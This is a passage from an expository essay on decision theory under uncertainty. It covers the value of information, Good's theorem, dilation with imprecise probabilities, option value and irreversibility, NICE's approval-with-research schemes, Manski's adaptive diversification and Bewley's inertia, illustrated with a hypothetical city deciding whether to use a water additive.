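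Published calculations compare the value of a trial's information with the trial's costs, both in money. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence* estimated that a trial of this bladder test, which some surgeons perform before operating, would produce information worth £30 million. Subtracting £1.8 million for running the trial and £8.9 million in opportunity costs left £19 million. The best trial size was 404 women, allowing for those who would not return their questionnaires.

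The £30 million figure is somewhat suspect, however. The same analysis put the net benefit of the test at £160 per woman, with a 95% confidence interval from £144 to £235. If that interval captured all the uncertainty, there would be practically no chance that the test was the worse option, and further research would be worth almost nothing. The £30 million must therefore come from a much wider uncertainty than the interval shows, and an estimate of the value of information is only as reliable as the uncertainty assumed in calculating it.

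Sometimes a programme can go ahead without research first. *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research* gives the example of a health programme that would prevent a net loss of 368 years of healthy life, after allowing for what the same money could do elsewhere. The programme is worth running unless its effect is below a certain threshold. Given the chance of that and the harm it would do, research would be expected to save 59 healthy years. Spending $17,800 elsewhere could buy the same amount of health, so a funder should pay no more than that for the research, which is too little to cover much of a trial.

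No study can be worth more than perfect information, so a quick calculation can rule out a study before anyone designs it. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* applies this to trials already under way. At each interim analysis, the investigators ask whether continuing would be worthwhile even if the next batch of patients removed all uncertainty. If not, they can stop the trial without the harder calculation of how much they could expect to learn from the next batch.

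### Adopting on the average, researching on the spread

The economist Karl Claxton used this theory to argue, in *The irrelevance of inference* (1999), that whether a difference is statistically significant should have no bearing on which treatment to use. In his view, a health service should adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, however uncertain that is, and use the uncertainty to decide whether to pay for more research.

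*A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* summarises the case against significance tests. A non-significant result does not help anyone choose between treatments, because there may still be a large difference between them. A significant result comes with a p-value, which concerns the case where the treatments do not differ, and in that case it does not matter which one people get.

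The trial discussed earlier estimated the additive's net effect at +20 with a standard error of 20, so a 5% test would reject the additive. With a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 40, the city's revised expectation is +16, with a standard deviation of about 18. Claxton would therefore have the city use the additive and decide separately whether to study it further. Perfect information would now be worth 1.8 units, so a further study costing 1 unit might be worthwhile and one costing 2 would not. A city that waits for significance treats these two decisions as one and gives up 16 expected units while it waits.

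*Decision curve analysis* makes the same argument about statistical models that predict which patients need treatment. Requiring a statistically significant improvement in net benefit could mean studying millions of patients, and effective models would go unused in the meantime. The paper compares the problem to a statistician choosing between two bus routes. The statistician should take the route that looks better on the data so far, even if the difference is not significant, and might sensibly record the journey time to inform the next choice.

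Claxton's rule depends on an unbiased expected value. An estimate of +20 for the best-looking of ten additives is mostly luck if the ten differ little, and shrinking the estimate to correct for this may leave nothing. If a company chose what to submit, the regulator may still want Tetenov's stricter test as a deterrent. Deciding separately whether to adopt the additive and whether to research it also assumes that the city can keep studying it once everyone is drinking it, and can withdraw it if the results are bad. Bus passengers can do both. The two decisions interact when a health service has to decide whether to pay for a drug that is still in trials. Vervaart's *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* gives a method for deciding whether the current evidence is enough or whether to wait for longer follow-up of the same patients.

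### Whether free evidence can hurt

As long as the city does not read blanks as zeros, measuring first has had a value of zero or more, before subtracting costs, in every calculation so far. The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this result in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. If a horse has one probability of winning given a little evidence and another given a lot, and both are correct relative to their evidence, why base a bet on the second? Good answered that someone who maximizes expected utility can expect to do at least as well by looking at free evidence before choosing. Others had reached similar results before him, including Savage, Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note, and the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson in 1931.

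The proof takes a few lines. Let f(j, k) be the probability that a study gives result k, multiplied by the expected utility of option j given that result. Without the study, the city must choose a single option for all results, so the best it can do is

maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

With the study, it can choose a different option for each result:

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k).

The second total can't be smaller than the first, because the city could always pick the same option for every result. It is larger unless one option is best whatever the study finds, in which case the study can't change the choice.

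*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) illustrates the theorem with two urns, one full of black marbles and the other full of white ones. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn and draws a marble from it. You can bet that the marble is black, winning 3 if you are right and losing 1 if you are wrong. Without more information, the bet is worth 1 on average. If you learn which urn it is before deciding, you bet only when it is the black one, and your average gain rises to 1.5.

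The theorem concerns expectations, so a particular study may still mislead. It also assumes that the information is "free", meaning that it changes nothing except the choice. Learning the end of a novel you are reading would not qualify, because it also spoils the book. Finally, the decision-maker has to use the information correctly. Deming's operator had free and perfectly accurate data on where each marble landed, and he doubled the variance by reacting to it. A city that reads blanks as zeros can go wrong in the same way.

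### When learning widens the range

Good's proof uses a single prior, and a city that knows nothing about an additive has trouble justifying one. It might prefer to use the set of all priors it considers reasonable. Philosophers call such beliefs imprecise probabilities. With these, free evidence can look harmful even to someone who makes no mistakes.

Bradley and Steele change the urns to show how. Ten black and ten white marbles are now divided between two urns, ten to each, in unknown proportions. A fair coin again selects the urn. The probability of drawing black is exactly one half, because any extra black marbles in one urn are missing from the other. If you then learn that the coin selected urn X, the probability of black could be anywhere from 0 to 1, because urn X may hold any number of black marbles from none to ten. The same would have happened with urn Y. Wasserman and Seidenfeld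 (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, describe dilation as a uniform loss of precision, in which the range of probabilities widens whatever you learn.

A similar thing could happen to the city. Suppose the additive does 30 units of good in one type of water and 10 units of harm in another. Half of all cities have one type and half have the other, and this city does not know which it has, so the expected net effect is +10. A free test would show whether the city's water is type X or type Y, but nobody knows which type the additive suits, so after the test the expected net effect could be anything from −10 to +30.

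The city's next choice depends on its rule for handling the range. One rule, usually written Γ-maximin, is to pick the option with the highest expected value under the least favourable prior in the set. Before the test, every prior gives the additive an expected value of +10, so the city would use it. After the test, whatever the result, the least favourable prior gives −10, so the city would refuse the additive and get 0. Because the city can foresee this, it would give up as much as 10 units of value to avoid the test. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld published examples of this kind in 2008, and Bradley and Steele discuss them.

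Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that people who represent their uncertainty by a set of probabilities are sometimes better off paying to remain ignorant, even when the information is relevant. They could instead take the test and ignore the result if they were able to commit to doing so. A plan to use the additive whatever the test shows is worth +10 under every prior, so a city that could bind itself to the plan would lose nothing by testing. The city loses by testing because it expects to reconsider once it has the result.

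Bradley and Steele blame the decision rule instead. They favour a more permissive rule that excludes an option only if some other option is better under every prior in the set. They picture the priors as members of a committee. By Good's theorem, each member would be glad to learn if that member alone made the later choice. The committee might choose something else, but it might also choose what that member wants, so no member can be sure that learning will turn out worse. In the urn example, a member who is certain that urn X is all black values learning at anything from −0.5 to 1.5, depending on what the committee does later, and values betting without learning at 1. They prove that learning is always permissible under this rule.

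The rule's advantage is modest, because it never requires the city to pay to avoid evidence but still allows it. Bradley and Steele think no plausible rule for imprecise beliefs can do better. A rule that ranks all options, such as Γ-maximin, has to violate the principle that mixing two options with the same third one should not reverse the preference between them. Violating that principle leads to cases in which the rule requires paying to avoid evidence.

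Dilation is less of a threat to someone deciding whether to study an additive than the philosophy suggests. It needs a test whose result nobody can interpret, and the natural response is to find out how to interpret it. If the city learned both its water type and which type the additive suits, it would use the additive only where it worked and would expect 15 units instead of 10. As with the bidding company, the two facts are worth more together than apart, and here knowing the water type is worth nothing without knowing which type the additive suits.

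### Bounds on the value without a trusted prior

The larger objection is still that every figure for the value of measuring has come from a prior over the benefit and the cost, and the city was going to measure because it had no idea of either. If it refuses to make up a prior to justify adopting the additive, it can hardly use a made-up prior to justify a study.

A city that knows only the range of the net benefit N can still put a ceiling on the value of perfect information. If N lies between −L and U, that value is highest under the prior that puts all its weight on the two ends and has a mean of zero, where it equals UL/(U + L). This is 50 units for a range of −100 to 100 and about 33 for −100 to 50. A study that costs more than this is not worth buying under any prior. The ceiling also equals the largest regret of a city that splits its residents between the intervention and no intervention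 in the proportion that minimizes that regret. A city that follows minimax regret can therefore reach the same limit without a prior. For the range of −100 to 100, paying for a perfect study that costs less than 50 units keeps the largest regret below what splitting gives.

The value of information has no corresponding positive lower bound. It is zero under a prior that is certain of the sign of N. A city that applies maximin to the net effect will never pay anything to find out whether it should have acted, because if the study finds that the additive is harmful, the city is worse off than under the status quo by the cost of the study.

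The value of measuring lies between zero and the ceiling, and a range of reasonable priors often narrows it enough to be useful. This is because it varies less across those priors than the choice it informs. The reference classes discussed earlier gave the additive a mean anywhere from −23 to +16, so whether to use it depends on the class chosen. If the average gain and loss are again both 33 units, perfect information is worth about 5 units under Fisher's random steps, the least favorable class, about 9 under company-funded trials, and about 15 under publicly funded trials. People who cannot agree on whether to use the additive could still agree to spend 3 units on a very accurate study of it, but they would have to argue about spending 10.

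Suppose the city uses a bell-curve prior and considers any mean from −20 to 20 and any standard deviation from 20 to 50 reasonable. Perfect information is then worth between 1.7 and 19.9 units. The low end comes from the most confident priors, which are also where the method is easiest to abuse. With a mean of −20, perfect information is worth 7.9 units if the standard deviation is 40 and less than a tenth of a unit if it is 10. Someone who is wrongly sure of the answer will calculate that a study is pointless and never see the result that would have corrected them. In the 1980s, many doctors were sure enough about suppressing extra heartbeats to prescribe drugs for it widely. Given their beliefs, a large trial would have seemed to be worth little.

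The calculation also covers only the outcomes included in it. If the additive damages hearing but the city pays for a trial of its effect on stomach illness, the trial will not find the damage. The value assigned to the trial beforehand will also have been based on a net effect that leaves out the hearing damage residents experience. Spotify partly addresses this problem by monitoring a fixed list of measures in every experiment. Such monitoring adds to the cost of each study, and no prior over the listed outcomes can show what it is worth.

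## Learning by waiting or by acting

A study is one way to find out what an intervention does. The city can also learn this without a study while it waits, perhaps because a neighbouring city already uses the additive. In other cases nobody can learn the effects without intervening. Whether the usual advice to wait and see is good depends on whether waiting will teach decision-makers anything, and on whether they could undo the intervention if it went badly.

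### The additive over ten years

Suppose the additive has the same net effect, N, every year for ten years, and N follows the symmetric prior. The city learns N either at the end of the first year or never. If it learns N, it can from then on use the additive only if N is positive, which is worth 16.7 units a year, as calculated earlier.

If the city adopts the additive and can never stop, it gets an average of 0 units a year for ten years. If it waits a year and learns N from a neighbour's experience, it gets nothing in the first year and 9 × 16.7 = 150 units over the next nine. But if only use in the city can reveal N, the city learns nothing by waiting, so waiting is worth 0. If the city can stop, it can use the additive for a year at an expected net effect of 0, then keep it or drop it. This option is worth 150 units whether the city learns N from its own use or from a neighbour's.

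| Plan | Value if knowledge arrives anyway | Value if it comes only from trying | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt and never stop | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Use it for a year, then decide | 150 | 150 | 100 |
| Try it on 1% of residents for a year, then decide | 150 | 150 | 1 |

The last row assumes that 1% of the residents are enough to reveal N. If they are, the small trial exposes far fewer people if the additive is harmful, but gives up 99% of the first year's gain if it is good. These effects cancel only because the prior is symmetric, which makes the small trial worth as much on average as a year of full use. The small trial would be worth less than full use if the city expected a net benefit, and more if it expected a net loss.

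Acting blind is a bad plan here only when the city can't stop. Waiting is just as bad when only use brings knowledge.

### Option value

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible choices of this kind. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument using the example of a tract of land that someone can develop now, later or never. Development is irreversible, and the future benefits become known at the start of the second period.

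Suppose developing a valley now brings 10 units more in the first period than preserving it. In the second period the difference will be +60 or −40, with equal chances, so it averages +10. Developing now is therefore worth 10 + 10 = 20. Preserving now is worth more, ½ × 60 = 30, because an owner who waits will develop only if the news is good. An analyst who ignores learning would value preserving at only 10, the average gain from developing in the second period, and would wrongly conclude that the owner should develop now.

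The 20 units that the analyst left out are the option value of preserving the valley. If X is the second-period benefit of developing, the general formula is

E[max(X, 0)] − max(E[X], 0).

The option value is never negative, for the same reason that free evidence cannot hurt in Good's theorem. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. According to an OECD text on cost-benefit analysis, it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn more. If the owner would know no more in the second period than in the first, the two terms would be equal and the option value would be zero.

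Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, shows that this quantity differs from the option value that economists use for business investments, although Fisher treats the two as equivalent. The first is the value of learning for an owner who has already decided to preserve, which is 20 here. The second is the net advantage of preserving over developing, given that the owner will learn, which is 10. Adding the 20 to a calculation that already allows for learning would count the value of learning twice.

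*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives investors a rule based on this idea. An investor should commit to an irreversible project only if the loss from delay is greater than the chance that committing is a mistake, multiplied by the average size of that mistake. For a city that could never stop using the additive, the expected loss from a year's delay is 0. The chance of a mistake is one half and its average size is about 300 units (nine years at about 33 units a year), which multiply to about 150. The city should therefore wait if a neighbour will reveal N. With a bell-curve prior and a standard deviation of 40, committing at once would beat waiting only if the expected net effect were above about 36 units a year.

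Good outcomes don't appear in the rule, and Bernanke called this the "bad news principle". Suppose a city is considering an additive that it could never withdraw. The additive is sure to bring 5 units in its first year. After that, it is equally likely to bring 1,000 units a year for nine years or −30 units a year for nine years. Committing now is worth 4,370 units on average, but waiting a year to find out is worth 4,500. Raising the 1,000 to a million would not strengthen the case for committing now, because a city that waits will adopt the additive after good news and collect the same gains. Maoz (2004) gives this explanation in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* and shows that the principle also holds in a model with many periods.

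If the later effect is instead either +2 or −1 a year, committing is worth 9.5 and waiting is worth 9. The city should therefore commit to this additive at once, even though it should wait on the far more promising one. The size of the average gain is a poor guide to whether to commit now.

The principle takes the first-year return as given. If better prospects also raised that return, waiting would mean giving up more. Bernanke adds that uncertainty has no effect on when to invest if nobody expects it to shrink soon. So a city that refuses an irrevocable additive because "we don't know enough yet" needs some reason to expect to learn more soon.

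### When inaction is irreversible

Now suppose the city's pipes will corrode beyond repair unless treatment starts this year, and the city can stop the treatment at any time. Only starting keeps both choices open. If the treatment's net effect has the same symmetric prior as the additive's, starting is worth 150 units and not starting is worth 0. The argument of Arrow, Fisher and Henry then supports intervening, because the choice that can still be reversed is the one with option value.

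In climate policy, both acting and waiting can be hard to reverse. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that a power company cannot recover the money it spends on emissions-control equipment, which is a reason to delay. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, and some of the damage to ecosystems is permanent, which is a reason to act early. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes the same tension between emitting too much today and investing too much in equipment that turns out to be wasted. Pindyck also summarizes an earlier model by Kolstad, in which faster learning called for lower initial emissions if the policy had no unrecoverable costs. With such costs, faster learning could call for either higher or lower initial emissions.

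Pindyck's own model illustrates how much unrecoverable costs matter. In its simplest version, total harm is proportional to the stock of pollution, the harm per unit fluctuates unpredictably, and a government can pay once to end emissions for good. Without uncertainty, the government should pay when the present value of the avoided harm equals the cost. With uncertainty, it should wait until the harm per unit is γ/(γ − 1) times as high, where γ depends on the discount rate and on how the harm per unit changes over time. If the harm per unit has no trend and a yearly standard deviation of 20%, and the discount rate is 4%, then γ is 2 and the government should wait until the harm per unit is twice as high. With a standard deviation of 10%, the factor is about 1.4. A longer-lasting pollutant justifies acting at a lower level of harm per unit but doesn't change this factor.

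Many economists had taken the 1974 work to mean that the prospect of better information justifies stronger cuts in emissions now. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) found that even the simplest model of global warming does not meet the conditions under which Epstein (1980) proved such a result. In the working-paper version, they also adapted an empirical model and found that for most parameter values the prospect of learning justified smaller cuts now. A likely reason is that a society that expects to learn can cut more later if the damage proves serious, so it needs less insurance now. The irreversibility of emissions matters only if later cuts could not make up for earlier inaction.

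The finding compares one level of cuts with another. It doesn't imply that the best level today is zero. A model that includes a sudden, permanent catastrophe might produce a different result.

### Why larger actions teach more

A small trial often doesn't reveal everything, which makes it less attractive. The economist Edward Prescott pointed out in 1972 that the size of an action affects how much anyone can learn from it. In Brainard's model, an action of size P moves the economy by kP, where k is unknown, and a random disturbance with standard deviation σ also moves it. If the planner estimates k from the result, the standard error is σ/P. Doubling the action therefore halves the error, and the planner can't learn anything about k without acting.

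Brainard's formula gives the best size of action for a single period. A slightly larger action barely raises the expected loss in that period, because the loss is nearly flat around its minimum, and it improves the estimate of k for later periods. Someone who will face the same problem again should therefore usually take a somewhat larger action than the formula gives.

Learning also changes the case in which the planner has no idea which way the action will push. In a single period, any action then raises the expected loss, by s²P², where s is the standard deviation of k. Suppose the same gap D will return in each of n later periods, and the planner's uncertainty about k follows a bell curve centred on zero. A small experiment reduces the later losses by about nD²s²P²/σ² in total. It pays if this is more than s²P², which means that

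nD² > σ².

If the gap is 10 and the disturbance has a standard deviation of 20, one later period is not enough to justify an experiment, because the squared gap (100) is less than the variance (400). Five later periods are enough. So acting blind can be better than doing nothing when a large problem keeps coming back, even though it was always worse in the single-period model.

Van Wijnbergen and Willems (2012) argue in *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* that even people who doubt that emissions cause global warming should want to cut emissions, because the cut would help to show what drives the warming. A large increase in emissions would also be informative, but much harder to undo.

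### Approval with research and only in research

When a promising drug has little evidence behind it, a health service must choose whether to wait or try it. In Britain, NICE compares the health a treatment is expected to produce with the health that the same money would produce elsewhere. The difference is a net effect in the sense used here. *Informing a decision framework for when NICE should recommend the use of health technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2012) sets out four decisions NICE can make: approve the treatment, reject it, approve it while research continues ("approval with research"), or allow it only for patients who take part in a study ("only in research").

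The ten-year example shows when each option is best. The table uses a bell-curve prior with a standard deviation of 40, under the assumptions that one year of research reveals the truth, research is free, and a study involves too few patients to affect the totals. Rejecting the treatment is worth 0.

| Expected net effect per year | Approve, with no further research | Only in research for a year | Approve with research for a year |
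|---|---|---|---|
| +40 | 400 | 390 | 430 |
| +20 | 200 | 251 | 271 |
| −20 | −200 | 71 | 51 |
| −80 | −800 | 3 | −77 |

Approval with research is best when the expected effect is positive, but it may be impossible. Claxton and colleagues explain that companies have little incentive to pay for a trial once NICE has approved their product, and doctors are unlikely to think it ethical to withhold an approved treatment from half the patients in a trial. NICE must then choose between the options in the first two columns. If the expected effect is +40, today's patients would lose more from a year's delay than later patients would gain from the research, so NICE should approve the treatment. If it is +20, NICE should restrict the treatment to research, even though it expects the treatment to do good.

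At −20, restricting the treatment to research is best. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues add in *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies With, Without, or Only in Research* (2016) that some evidence, such as on rare side effects or on which patients benefit most, comes only from widespread use. In that case, NICE could still approve the treatment temporarily despite the expected harm, because approval with research is worth 51 and rejection is worth 0. At −80, research is worth so little that NICE should probably reject the treatment.

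Irrecoverable costs favour restricting a treatment to research. Suppose the treatment with an expected effect of +20 needs equipment that costs 90 units. Restricting it to research is then worth 193, compared with 181 for approval with research, because hospitals buy the equipment only if the results justify it. Delaying treatment can also make sense for individual patients when it does harm, or costs a lot, before it does good. If the disease is chronic and the patient can safely wait, the doctor can put off that early loss until the results arrive. Claxton and colleagues note that a lower price strengthens the case for immediate approval, but that even a free treatment may belong only in research if it might do enough harm.

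NICE now has a formal version of approval with research. NICE's *Managed access* explains that NHS patients can receive a medicine for up to five years while the health service and the company collect data on it. Two funds, each with £340 million a year, pay for the medicines, and NICE makes a new decision when that period ends. In October 2026, NICE also backed temporary use of software that helps detect prostate cancer on scans while researchers gather more evidence on its value, according to pharmaphorum's *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use*.

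The data often leave the original questions open. *Does Participation in the UK Cancer Drugs Fund Resolve Uncertainty* (Okediji, Austin and colleagues) examined 12 randomly chosen cases from the fund for cancer medicines. NICE had named 30 uncertainties when the medicines entered the fund. By the time of the second decision, 37% were resolved, 17% partly resolved and 47% unresolved. These figures are preliminary and count a minor uncertainty the same as a decisive one. The fund for non-cancer medicines may produce even less evidence, since Barham (2026), in *England's Innovative Medicines Fund Falls Short on Evidence*, reports that it is mainly used for interim funding of medicines that NICE has already recommended.

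NICE nevertheless recommended 96% of the medicines it reassessed after managed access, according to the health minister Baroness Merron (2026), in *Cancer: Medical Treatments*. This could mean that NICE admits only good candidates, that companies cut their prices to secure the second approval, or that a drug is hard to withdraw once patients rely on it. The last explanation would be the most worrying, because the value of the trial period depends on NICE being able to withdraw the drug. In 2012 Claxton and colleagues did not think NICE could credibly threaten to withdraw a treatment merely because a company had failed to do the promised research.

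The cancer treatment Tecartus shows how difficult withdrawal can be even after the data arrive. A laboratory alters a patient's own immune cells to attack the cancer. NICE's *Brexucabtagene autoleucel for treating relapsed or refractory mantle cell lymphoma* first recommended it within the cancer fund, before the final survival data were available, because early estimates suggested that it could be cost-effective. Merron told Parliament that 202 patients with this blood cancer received it through the fund over about five years. In December 2025, NICE's final draft guidance recommended against further use. The treatment had performed less well in practice than in trials, according to The Independent's *Appeal launched after cancer treatment withdrawn from NHS* (2026).

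Anthony Nolan's *Charities and patients welcome NICE decision to reconsider* (2026) reports that three charities appealed and that NICE agreed in June 2026 to reconsider. Ahmed (2026), in *Blood Cancer: Medical Treatments*, says that patients who have already started the treatment can continue even if NICE confirms its decision. The appeal may be justified, but it shows that a formally reversible decision can take a long time to reverse.

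### Treating a growing share

Manski proposes a different way to learn while acting, which he calls "adaptive diversification". Each year, the planner splits the population using the minimax regret rule and the bounds the evidence supports by then. He illustrates this with the school district, where pupils complete an average of 2.7 grades of high school. The district begins by enrolling 32.5% of its pupils in the summer programme.

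A year later, 90% of those pupils have completed first grade. Their final average must therefore be at least 0.9, and it can't be above 3.9, because the other 10% have already lost a year. The formula now gives (3.9 − 2.7)/(3.9 − 0.9), or 40%. The bounds narrow further as more results arrive.

| Years after the start | Range for the average number of grades | Share of new pupils enrolled |
|---|---|---|
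| 0 | 0 to 4 | 32.5% |
| 1 | 0.9 to 3.9 | 40% |
| 2 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 70% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 100% |

The district chooses the pupils at random, so each year's intake is also an experiment. Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, stresses that the rule treats each group as well as possible, in the minimax regret sense, given what the planner knows at the time. The district therefore doesn't treat the first pupils worse in order to benefit later ones.

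Ordinary trials differ from this in three ways. US drug approval trials typically give the new drug to two or three thousand people, even if millions might eventually take it. Participants are volunteers, who may not resemble other patients. And because trials are short, researchers often measure a substitute for the outcome they care about, such as cholesterol instead of heart attacks, which can mislead them, as in CAST, where drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats increased deaths.

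Manski, in *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice with Application to Drug Approval*, suggests that regulators could permit limited sales of a new drug while long trials measure the outcomes that matter. They would allow more sales as the evidence improved and make a final decision once they had enough evidence. Unlike managed access, which offers a drug to everyone eligible, this approach would keep a large group on the old treatment. That group is useful for comparison only if chance, rather than money or persistence, determines who gets the new drug.

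Learning alone doesn't justify such large shares. For the additive, adaptive diversification would treat half the city in the first year. If treating 1% of the residents is enough to reveal N, treating another 49% reveals nothing more and raises the largest possible loss from 1 to 50. The larger share does protect against regret, because with a 1% trial the city could miss 99 units of benefit in the first year. A planner who cares more about harm done than about benefit missed would keep the first group small and expand quickly if the results were good.

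The opposite danger is never trying the intervention. Manski argues in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* that institutions that favour the status quo can prevent a society from learning the merits of innovations. If a city demands proof of benefit before any use, and proof comes only from use, it will refuse the additive every year, gain 0 each time, and never find out if refusing was a mistake. Approving the additive at least produces results that can expose a bad decision.

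Manski accepts that deference to the status quo may have benefits that outweigh this drawback. A society can also defer to the status quo on permanent, large-scale changes and defer less on small trials that it can stop. Federal systems do something like this when one state tries a policy that the others have rejected. In 1932 the American judge Louis Brandeis praised this arrangement because it let a single state experiment "without risk to the rest of the country".

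### When trying does not teach

All the gains from a trial depend on it revealing the net effect, and some harms appear too late for that. If the city needs five years to learn N instead of one, a reversible trial of the additive is worth 5 × 16.7, or 83 units, instead of 150. Using the additive throughout the city for those five years also raises the largest possible loss from 100 to 500. It is worse still if the benefits appear at once and the harms appear after the trial has ended. The city will then see only benefits, expand the programme and learn of the harms after everyone has been drinking the additive for years, when stopping won't help people who are already going to fall ill.

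Few trials are large enough to detect rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one person in 10,000, a trial would have to treat about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such injury, and one is rarely enough to show that the drug was the cause. Temporary approval with careful monitoring has an advantage over a small trial in detecting these harms, provided that somebody records the injuries and can connect them to the drug.

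A well-run trial can also answer a different question from the one the decision-maker faces. In the Perry Preschool Project, an American experiment, 67% of the children who received preschool later graduated from high school, compared with 49% of those who did not. Manski shows that, from these data alone, the graduation rate under a voluntary programme could be anywhere from 16% to 100%. If parents always chose the worse option for their child, which is implausible, only the children who would have graduated either way would do so, and they might be as few as 67 + 49 − 100 = 16%. The rate is certain to fall between 49% and 67% only with further assumptions, for instance that preschool never harms a child's chances.

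Finally, the effects may spread to people outside the treated group. Suppose the additive washes into a river that supplies both the treated district and its neighbours, and it does 10 units of harm per thousand people in the treated district and 8 in the others. A comparison between the districts will show only 2 units of harm per thousand. Researchers can avoid this by comparing areas that don't share a river, but they will then have far fewer independent observations. A country with 20 separate river basins has only 20 basins to assign at random, however many people live in them.

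## Whether doing nothing deserves to be the default

When nobody can find out in time what an intervention does, people usually leave things as they are. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Nobody knows what the intervention would do.
2. People know what will happen without it, or at least have a better idea.
3. Where the evidence favours neither option, one should take the option whose effects are better known.

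For an untested additive, the first premise is true by assumption. The argument therefore depends on how well the city can predict what will happen without the additive, and on whether knowing more about an option is a reason to prefer it.

### What anyone knows about the status quo

Doing nothing has a net effect of 0 only because N measures effects relative to the status quo. The 0 doesn't measure how healthy the residents will be in ten years if they drink untreated water.

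Call that future health W. With the additive it will be W + N, so a city that acts faces both uncertainties. If W and N are independent, doing nothing has the less uncertain outcome, but how much less depends on how uncertain W already is. Under the symmetric prior, N has a standard deviation of about 41. If the standard deviation of W is 20, the additive raises it to 45. If the standard deviation of W is 200, the additive raises it to 204, an increase of only 2%.

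If W and N are correlated, Friedman's condition applies again, and the additive makes the future more predictable when their correlation is below −σN/(2σW), where σN and σW are their standard deviations. When σW is 200, a correlation of −0.11 is enough, so the additive only has to help slightly more in the futures where untreated water turns out worst. When σW is 20, no correlation is negative enough. People can therefore predict the result of doing nothing better than the result of using the additive when conditions are steady, but not necessarily when pipes are corroding at an unknown rate.

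Knowing the status quo well is not a reason to keep it if it is bad. In Manski's X-pox example, everyone who goes untreated is certain to die.

Okun asked what the world would have to be like for governments to do best by never adjusting their policies. He first described an "activist's paradise", in which policymakers foresee everything and can always hit their target. One might expect fixed policies to be best in the opposite case, complete ignorance. But policy would then appear unrelated to the economy, which is why Okun saw no presumption in favour of steady settings there. He listed four assumptions that would make fixed policies best:

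- The economy returns promptly to a good path by itself.
- People know the long-run effects of policy well enough to choose the right setting.
- The short-run effects of changing the setting are very uncertain.
- Keeping the setting fixed costs nothing.

Only the third assumption is about ignorance, while the first two require a good deal of knowledge about the system the government is leaving alone. Applied to the water supply, they would require knowing that the residents are healthy, that they recover from disturbances, and that untreated water will keep them healthy.

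Okun also points out that holding one quantity steady lets others move. If a central bank keeps the money supply growing at a constant rate, interest rates will still rise when the government stimulates the economy strongly. "Leaving the water alone" is similarly ambiguous. In a city with corroding pipes, it could mean adding nothing or keeping the water as clean as it is today, which would require treatment.

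### Bewley's theory of inertia

Preferring the better-known option needs its own justification. Under the curved utility used earlier, the additive's wider spread of outcomes counts against it by only about 4 units. Truman Bewley's *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002) gives the status quo a much stronger position.

Bewley drops the standard assumption that a person can rank any two options. In his theory, a person has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and prefers one option to another only if it has a higher expected value under every distribution. If neither option does, the person has no preference between them. Bewley then assumes inertia, meaning that people stay with the status quo unless they prefer the alternative.

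Under the reference classes discussed earlier, the additive's mean net effect ranged from −23 to +16. If the city regards every prior with a mean in that range as admissible, it has no preference, so under Bewley's theory it does nothing. If trials moved the range to between 2 and 30, the city would adopt the additive.

Bewley wanted to explain why people who disagree about probabilities rarely bet with each other outside casinos and racetracks, when the standard theory implies they should be eager to. In his theory, someone who puts the chance of an event anywhere between 30% and 60% will pay less than $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, and will sell such a ticket only for more than $60. At prices in between, they neither buy nor sell. Two people will bet with each other only if one's lowest probability for the event is above the other's highest. Bewley thought similar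 reluctance might explain why many insurance markets do not exist and why wages are slow to change.

Even if this describes people correctly, it does not give the city a reason to behave the same way. Bewley himself writes that "inertia is not a consequence of rationality". He calls it an extra assumption consistent with rationality, and accepts that choosing an option that is not comparable with the status quo would be equally rational.

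Suppose instead that the city has been adding the chemical for years without studying it. Stopping then has a mean net effect of between −16 and +23, so under Bewley's theory the city keeps adding it. The city knows no more than in the original case, but the inertia assumption now favors using the additive. In one version of the theory, the status quo is whatever a person had planned before a new option unexpectedly appeared. A city that had already decided to start using the additive next year would therefore need a reason to cancel.

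One of Bewley's two main defences of inertia is that it protects people from losing money through a cycle of swaps. Someone who chooses arbitrarily among options they cannot rank might pay a small fee to swap A for B, then swap B for C and C for A, ending up where they started but without the fee. Inertia prevents this because each swap has to be an improvement. But Bewley notes that when people can foresee the series of choices, following a sensible plan for the whole series also prevents it. A city that adopted the additive and then kept it would also avoid such a cycle.

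His other defence is that inertia makes life simpler, because people change their plans less often and have fewer proposals to consider. This is a benefit, but Bewley also gives an example in which inertia leaves someone worse off. Someone borrows against an uncertain income and ignores the small chance that an insurer will later offer to cover it. When the offer comes, buying is not an improvement under every admissible probability, so they decline. If they had borrowed slightly more at the start and planned to buy insurance if it was offered, they would have been better off under every admissible probability, however unlikely the offer was.

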